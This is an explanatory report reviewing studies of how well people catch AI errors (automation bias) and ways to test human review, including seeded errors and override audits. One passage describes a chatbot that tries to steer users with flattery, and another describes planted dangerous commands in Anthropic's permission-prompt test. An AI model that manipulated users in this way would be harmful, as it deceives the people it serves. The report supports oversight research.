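Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when a usually accurate AI system starts to fail. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in testing, but edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six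 of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of the malfunction.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors. That is low, because there were only two possible answers and a coin toss would catch half of the errors. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

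Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to answer first and could then change their answer, a form of cognitive forcing that had reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments but did not help here. On the last ten recordings, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, that gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a benefit.

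The physicians who judged first gave initial answers that were no less accurate at the end of the study than at the beginning, and more accurate than their final answers. They could still tell the sounds apart, but gave up right answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the promised 96% accuracy led the physicians to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI.

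The experiment's blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so we can't tell which of these the physicians were reacting to. Real faults may also be harder to notice than an AI that is wrong ten times in a row. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

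People in other experiments have noticed more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of participants who were not warned about errors said afterwards that they had noticed some. But noticing a few errors is easier than noticing a decline, and it did not stop people from taking bad advice. Those who accepted more of the AI's biased advice tended to rate it as more helpful.

### Flawed advice for trained physicians

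In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

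*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that grew through the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerves fail to signal properly to muscles. The altered recommendation was a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a different and usually fatal disease, and it cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

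Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Those averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the damage. If the physicians in the flawed group did as well on those three cases as the other group, they must have been right on only about 62% of the flawed ones to average 76.1% overall. That is a rough estimate of the catch rate, and it may be too high, because consulting the AI was voluntary and some physicians may have reached the right diagnosis without reading the bad advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since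 every participant had taken it.

Two earlier studies of medical images found similar or larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust what they believed was a new AI product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

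In the other study, led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used raised accuracy to only 63.9%, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the improvement was not statistically significant.

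### The same wrong grade under two labels

These experiments show that wrong advice does harm, but people might follow wrong advice from a colleague just as readily as from an AI. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague, and half that it came from an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the exercise's five answers were correct. In one version, four were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. In the other, one was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. Each teacher then entered the grade she thought fair.

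| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | "Marked by a colleague" | "Marked by an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After statistical adjustment, the algorithm label widened the gap on harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22%, but made no significant difference on lenient marks. A wrongful refusal in the benefits office corresponds to a harsh mark, so if officers behave like these teachers, the AI label would make them less likely to correct the more damaging kind of mistake.

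The label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under either label. The suggested mark was three points out, and the teachers' own grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points out on average, although they could read the correct grade off the checklist. Some of this error may reflect views about what a grade is for. Teachers commented that they allow for illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, which a checklist doesn't cover. No group graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion.

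Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers what they thought of the grader, and estimate that beliefs about its ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This part of the study is much less secure, because the teachers answered after grading and may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just done. The paper also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they deferred to the algorithm because it seemed more competent.

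*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier medical experiment that found no such difference. Gaube and others gave clinicians advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate, whatever its label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept an answer that someone else has supplied.

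### What a 7% bias rate means

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

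In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong when the AI was also wrong. The study reports this as a 7% rate of automation bias. The rate is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often experts caught the AI's errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold 140 times, for instance, the 38 would make up 27% of its errors. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, which also uses all readings as the base, junior physicians classifying deposits in neck arteries went from right to wrong in 33 of 800 readings, or 4.1%, mostly in borderline categories.

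The 38 may also include changes that had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one week may well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. The study had no comparison group that repeated the task without the AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a countdown, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But at the threshold where the decision changes, the AI corrected 29 wrong judgements and made 38 right ones wrong. Estimates can therefore become more accurate on average while more of the decisions based on them are wrong.

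Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. It seemed to make the errors worse, since the experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 points without it. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few for much certainty. The experts also moved somewhat closer to the AI's estimates when they were short of time, a statistically significant difference.

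### Rejecting advice that is right

An office that guards only against automation bias may make its officers too suspicious of AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection and chose a treatment, then received a test result and could revise both. Some got the result from an AI and others from a dipstick, the strip that doctors routinely use to test urine. The two were equally accurate.

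The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than in response to a dipstick test. If a dipstick result would raise a physician's estimate from 40% to 70%, the same result from the AI would raise it to about 58%. Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. These physicians worked in clinics that used less technology in general, but they practised and prescribed similarly to the others. Physicians have years of experience with dipsticks, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity with the AI and could shrink with use.

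Relying less on the AI did not make the physicians more cautious in treatment, and overall the AI led to more antibiotic prescriptions. Physicians who used it did not account for its positive and negative results being unequally informative. They also counted the same information twice when it appeared in two results, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray study did.

Cardiologists in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* missed diagnoses that an AI had pointed out. Five of them read 200 ultrasound scans of the heart, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without the AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but using it lowered their misdiagnosis rate only slightly. Most of the errors were in patients without the usual warning sign, a large pressure difference across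 the valve. The AI was most useful for these patients, but the cardiologists still relied on the pressure difference.

The same people can both trust wrong AI output and distrust right output. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians using an AI agent trusted wrong output in 23.9% of cases and distrusted right output in 4.6%, though the second figure comes from only five cases. Physicians also under-relied on the AI in the first ten recordings of the heart-sounds trial, where the AI was right nine times and they were right about eight. They must have rejected between about 10% of its right answers, if they never caught its one error, and about 21%, if they always caught it.

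Even the lower figure would make the benefits office's decisions worse overall. Officers who overturned 10% of the 9,600 correct recommendations would introduce 960 errors a month, more than the 400 there are to correct.

### Following the advice that fits a prejudice

People may also trust a system for some cases and not for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this but also found that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, which the researchers call *selective adherence*.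 This tendency was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that civil servants behave differently from the public anyway, or that the earlier result was a fluke.

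Selective adherence, if it occurs, is hard to see in an overall catch rate. Suppose the benefits officers catch 70% of wrongful refusals for claimants with Dutch-sounding names and 30% for claimants with foreign-sounding ones. If the two groups suffer equal numbers of wrongful refusals, the overall catch rate is 50%. But people can also reduce disparities in a system's output. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced.

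### Why people miss errors

Some errors get through because the person checking can't recognise them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, then had 2,784 online workers check them. The workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The same workers checked all of these figures, so differences in attitude or diligence between people can't explain the drop.

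Poor understanding also led the workers to reject correct answers. One figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity, and 21% of the workers accepted it.

Low effort had a smaller effect. Half of the workers had to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra step made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which wrong AI advice lowered people's accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. Money barely helped there either. If people were simply not trying, payment should have helped more, although Beck's bonus was only 75 pence.

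Attention is harder to test than effort, because a person can try hard and still look in the wrong place. Beck and colleagues found that people spent almost the same time on screens with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on screens with right ones (55 seconds), but these times don't show whether people read the relevant row. The 1999 flying experiment provides better evidence, because the only difference between the groups of students was the aid, and it drew attention away from gauges they could all read.

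Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate (weighted 0.55) and the AI's (weighted 0.44). Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, so a weight of 0.44 doesn't by itself show a bias. Stronger evidence is that experts still moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly. The heart-sounds trial suggests that anchoring isn't the whole explanation, because physicians who judged first abandoned their own answer even though they could have anchored on it.

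Trusting a system that is usually right can also be reasonable. Suppose a benefits officer who gets 93% of claims right alone disagrees with a system that gets 96% right, and their errors are unrelated. The system will be right and she will be wrong in 6.7% of all claims (0.96 × 0.07), and the reverse will be true in 3.7% (0.93 × 0.04). The system is therefore right in about 64% of their disagreements. If she has nothing else to go on, she should defer every time. Her catch rate would then be zero, but the office would make 400 errors a month instead of the 700 she and her colleagues would make alone.

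Most experiments can't separate this kind of trust from bias. The physicians in the heart-sounds trial had good reason to trust the system at first, when it was 96% accurate, and only those who noticed the decline had a reason to stop. The grading experiment separates the two better because the teachers had a checklist and no information about the algorithm's track record, so they didn't need to guess who was more likely to be right. Both groups also saw the same mark of 5, so anchoring can't explain why the label changed their grades.

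The last explanation is fear of blame. Officers may go along with the system because they can blame it if it is wrong, whereas they would be responsible for wrongly overruling it. Doctors may have grounds for such a fear. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The experiments described here hardly test this explanation, because nobody in them risked a lawsuit or a reprimand. In the grading study, teachers who saw the algorithm as responsible for its marks left more of the harsh ones unchanged. This fits the idea that people are less careful when someone else is responsible for the result, but the teachers gave those opinions after grading.

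### Does expertise protect?

Experience helped most where it made errors easier to see. In the mammogram study, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as less experienced ones, but still misread most of those images.

In the pathology study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could also mean ignoring good advice. The heart-sounds trial found no effect of experience, but it could easily have missed one because nearly half of the participants had no professional experience and only 11 were beyond their residency.

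Familiarity with technology doesn't seem to help. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Among Beck's online workers, attitude towards AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more right answers. More than half of the figures in that task were wrong, which favours sceptics. In an office where 4% are wrong, the same scepticism could easily do more harm than good.

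### From the laboratory to the office

Errors are far more common in most of these experiments than in a system that an organisation would actually buy.

| Experiment | People checking | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last ten recordings | 48 physicians and final-year students | 100% | 58% |
| Flawed chatbot advice | 22 physicians | 50% | About 62% (estimate) |
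| Emissions figures | 2,784 online workers | 57% | 31% to 82%, by type of error |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| Anthropic's dangerous commands | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to prove that rare errors are harder to catch, but the lowest catch rate comes from the test with the rarest errors. Officers at the benefits office would see one wrong recommendation in 25, and they would have quotas and interruptions that the participants in these experiments did not. Planted errors may also be easier to find than an AI's own mistakes, which often occur in ambiguous cases where people struggle too. For these reasons, catch rates may be higher in the laboratory than in practice.

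Other differences have the opposite effect. A doctor at work can examine the patient and an officer can ring the employer, while participants in an experiment usually have only what is on the screen. Participants also have little time to learn a system's weaknesses, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. *Black Box Warning* describes a study where clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary treatment. That implies a catch rate of about 75%, better than most of the laboratory figures. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received an AI's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. The doctors were evidently not copying the assessment, though the trial did not test how they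 would have responded to a wrong one.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the trial that most closely matches the benefits office. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Of those 120 errors, 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Pathologists did not catch all of the other 108, since the definition excludes cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway. At the same rate, the benefits office's 400 wrong recommendations would mislead officers about 40 times a month. The trial does not show how many of the other 360 they would correct.

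## Making human review work and testing that it does

If reviewers catch too few of a system's errors, an organisation can choose different reviewers, train them, change the order in which they see things or point them to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Experiments support several of these remedies, but most of those experiments used an AI that was wrong far more often than the benefits office's system. The office therefore has to test any remedy on its own claims.

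### Choosing reviewers by measured ability

In police work, facial-recognition software often proposes a match and a person makes the final call. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared how six such systems and nearly 4,000 people judged the similarity of faces. They also gave the people a standard test of face recognition, and scores varied widely. Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, reports that people who were good at recognising faces matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15% more often than others did. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi concludes that an organisation needs "a measure of how good a person is at this task", as it does for an AI model.

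That advice is sensible, but the study measured people's agreement with the algorithms, not how many of the algorithms' errors they caught. Someone who saw faces exactly as the software does would confirm all its false matches. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues used a task with right answers, in which people had to tell photographs of real people from AI-generated faces. The 36 "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, outperformed a typical sample by 15%. They beat a group of motivated, higher-performing people by only 7%, so some of the larger gap may be due to effort.

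The benefits office could test its officers on 40 closed files whose right answers it has established, attaching a wrong recommendation to half and a right one to the rest. It should score the wrong recommendations they correct separately from the right ones they overturn, because an officer who distrusts every recommendation would do well on the first measure. Luck also affects the scores on a short test. With 20 wrong recommendations, an officer who catches 70% in the long run will usually score anywhere between 50% and 90%. Even so, a test is better than going by seniority, which did not reliably predict which radiologists improved with an AI's help.

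Choosing the right reviewers matters most where people can't learn the skill. Biometric Update's *Human super recognizers teach AI how to recognize faces in new study* reports a researcher's view that ordinary people cannot train themselves to see as super-recognisers do. Reading a benefits file is probably easier to teach, since much of it is knowing the rules.

### Training and warnings

General training in AI does not prevent automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan followed a chatbot's flawed diagnoses even though they had all taken a course that covered how to evaluate its answers.

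Warnings have had some success. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found, across three experiments in a medical setting, that telling people about an AI's biases and errors made them less likely to adopt those biases. The timing of a warning may matter. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance with flattery. Some read a briefing on such tactics beforehand, while others saw an on-screen warning when the chatbot used one. Those who read the briefing pointed out more of the tactics but did not follow the chatbot significantly less often. The on-screen warning cut the share of steered choices that people accepted from 71.7% to 53.7%, although those who saw it reported no greater awareness of manipulation. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the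 briefing.

The office would probably gain more from teaching officers its own rules than from teaching them about AI. The online workers who checked emissions figures did worst on mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. A warning that the AI makes mistakes would not have shown them what those mistakes looked like.

### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the experiment that drew the most attention to cognitive forcing, or making people judge for themselves first. It asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

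| | No AI | AI with a plain explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it on questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people reject more good advice. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered about 72% of questions correctly with plain explanations and 67% with forcing.

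For the benefits office, that trade would increase errors overall. A 19-point rise in the catch rate would correct 76 more of the AI's 400 wrong recommendations, but a 5-point fall in accuracy on the 9,600 right ones would add 480 errors. The 5-point figure is a rough estimate and the true fall could be smaller, but even a one-point fall would add 96 errors. With the experiment's figures, forcing reduces errors only where the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases.

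People also liked the forcing designs less and rated the system as more complex. Those who trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the designs' benefit on the whole task, including the replacement, was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thought.

Later results have been mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. When the AI's assessment contradicted the statements, people who gave a verdict before seeing the assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first. But judging first did not help physicians in the heart-sounds trial. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people who had to write a reply to the on-screen warning did no better than people who got no warning. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study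 of mental health emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues, in which forcing did not offset biased advice.

Written work creates a further problem, because people can keep their own answer and add the AI's to it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people edit an AI's answers to questions about staff benefits. In one version, they had to write their own answer before they saw the AI's. Some then added the AI's answer to their own correct one, even where the two conflicted. Requiring people to write first improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented facts.

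Rebutting a person's first answer may also undo the benefit of having them decide before they see the AI's answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's answer was better than the person's first answer. People who received them relied on wrong advice about as much as people who received an ordinary explanation. If the office asks officers to decide first, it should then show them the system's facts rather than a rebuttal.

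### Making the check cheap

Explanations have often failed to stop people from following wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is because people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the effort of just agreeing. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will do neither and will simply accept the advice.

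They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for some people it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the route, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check worked better than those that were harder to check, such as the same route written out as "left, up, right".

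Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance, but a bonus barely helped the workers who checked emissions figures. This is probably because anyone can find a line that crosses a wall by trying harder, whereas those workers needed to know an accounting rule, which extra effort could not teach them.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of decision support for pilots, questions how often real applications meet the conditions under which explanations help. A reviewer can tell that a route highlighted in a maze is wrong by looking at the route, but a benefits system's summary can be consistent and still leave out a payslip. The office could make wrong figures and omissions easier to find by linking each figure to its source line and listing the documents the system did not use.

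Quick checks also make it reasonable for officers to check more recommendations. At a 4% error rate, an officer has to check 25 recommendations on average to come across one error. That takes more than eight hours if each check takes 20 minutes, but only 25 minutes if each check takes one minute.

### Pointing officers to doubtful advice

Some recommendations need more checking than others, and a cue can show reviewers which ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half saw only the recommendations. The others were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for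 each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three AI models of different families.

Physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. The prompts may therefore have recovered about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different physicians and models.

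This is the most promising remedy for an office with few errors, because people don't have to distrust everything. But the confidence interval includes effects too small to matter much, and the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of the accuracy message. The result also depends on the three rating models detecting the errors. They may be better at detecting errors that a researcher planted than mistakes they would make themselves.

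Suppose a second model in the benefits office flags 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 240 wrong recommendations and 480 right ones, so a third of the flagged recommendations would be wrong, compared with 4% of all recommendations. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 720 flagged claims would take officers 240 hours. The other 9,280 claims would still include 160 wrong recommendations, and officers might check those claims even less carefully because the second model hadn't flagged them.

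The wording of an AI's advice can also affect reviewers' decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Clinicians followed a biased AI when it recommended an action, but kept their own unbiased judgement when it only flagged a risk. An office could therefore have the second model write "check the household's income" instead of "this claim should be granted".

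### What an override rate can show

The override rate is weak evidence of whether human review works, although it is convenient because most organisations already record it. A low rate could mean that the system is very good or that nobody is checking it. Even a rate that matches the system's error rate proves little. In each of the three months shown in the table, benefits officers override exactly 400 of the 10,000 recommendations.

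| | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every override is right | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the overrides are right | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Officers override at random | 16 | 384 | 768 |

Public agencies seldom publish how often their officials disagree with an algorithm. The prison service in Catalonia uses an algorithm called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report by Saura and Aragó that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time. They compare this with an official finding that only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi had rated high risk went on to reoffend.

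The comparison is suggestive, but it does not prove that the officials were inattentive. The 18% applies only to inmates rated high-risk, while officials also agreed with low- and medium-risk ratings, many of which may have been right. A high-risk rating can also be sound even if most people who receive it don't reoffend, as long as they reoffend more often than others. Judging the officials requires knowing which ratings they changed and what happened to those inmates.

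An office can improve its overrides by auditing them. When a decision has only two possible answers, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. In the earlier example, 288 of the officers' 488 overrides a month were mistaken. If a senior officer investigated 200 overrides and found that 59% were mistaken, the 95% confidence interval would run from 52% to 66%. That range is all above half, so the office could conclude that the overrides were adding errors.

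Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also suggest watching for changes over time. Attention may be fading if reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or if a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect, but reviewers could also be getting faster because they are getting better, so the signs are a reason to run a test rather than proof that attention is fading.

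### Seeded errors

To find out how many errors reviewers miss, an office needs cases where it knows the recommendation is wrong, which it can create by placing known errors among the real cases. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the method, called threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a threat, such as a bomb, to the image of a passenger's bag, and the airport can measure how often screeners spot it.

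Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags. It measures screeners' performance, makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The higher frequency matters because people become less inclined to report a target when targets are rare.

The benefits office could do something similar with closed files. A senior officer would establish the correct decision, change the identifying details and attach a wrong recommendation. The file would join an officer's normal queue, and the software would block any letter or payment. The seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that audits have found, in similar proportions. If a third of the system's real errors come from missing documents, seeding only double-counted salaries would give a misleading catch rate. The office should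 also include closed files with correct recommendations, to measure how often officers wrongly overturn them.

The number of seeded errors determines how much the result can show. If officers catch a share *p* of *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

If they catch 50 of 100, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

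| Seeded errors | Caught | Likely range of the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 28% to 72% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

Waiting for natural errors takes far longer than seeding them. If a system is wrong on 1% of cases, an office has to review 10,000 cases to encounter 100 errors, and somebody has to establish the right answer in all 10,000 to identify the errors. At the benefits office's 4% error rate, officers would have to review 2,500 cases, which would take more than 800 hours at 20 minutes each. They could review 100 seeded files in about 33 hours, although preparing the files also takes time.

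A hundred seeded errors are enough for a first estimate but too few to detect modest changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%, the office would need nearly 400 seeded errors before the change and as many after it.

They are also too few for judging individuals. An officer who catches half of all errors in the long run has a 3% chance of missing all five seeded errors. Among 20 such officers with five seeded errors each, there is almost an even chance that at least one would miss all five.

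### The limits of seeding

Seeded errors can be easier to spot than real ones. Screeners who rated a sample of threat image projection images judged that 24% contained visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. Threats that fitted poorly with the other items in a bag were easier to detect. Such a test is likely to overstate how many real errors staff catch, and staff may learn to recognise seeded errors rather than real ones.

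Seeding must also not harm anyone outside the test. The office should use closed files, because a wrong recommendation in a live claim could leave a household without money if the software failed to stop the letter. In a hospital, past scans are safer, because a false finding in a current patient's record could lead to treatment before anyone revealed the test. For AI agents, the dangerous command can be a dummy, as it was in Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

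The test also involves deceiving staff. The office can reduce the deception by telling officers that it seeds errors, though not when, and by revealing each one after they have decided. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could later use the results in performance reviews. They add that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose. An officer who fears a reprimand for missing a seeded error might overturn anything that looks odd, including correct decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

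### Blind second review and outcome audits

An office also needs to know how its officers handle the system's own errors. It can find out through blind second review, in which another officer decides the same claim without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Reviewing 500 randomly chosen claims a month this way would take about 170 hours and cover about 20 wrong recommendations. That is too few to measure the catch rate precisely each month, but the errors are real, and the office can combine the results over a year.

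The second officer's answer may be wrong. Officers working alone get 7% of claims wrong, so she would make about 35 mistakes in 500 claims, more than the system's 20. A third person has to investigate the disagreements, and some errors will remain because both officers made the same mistake.

Outcome audits compare decisions with what happened afterwards, such as a successful appeal or the discovery that a claimant had undeclared income. They can reveal errors that nobody could have found by reading the file. But they are slow, and they miss people who never appeal. They are therefore best used to correct conclusions drawn from seeded errors and second reviews, and to decide which errors to seed next.

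### Losing the skill to check

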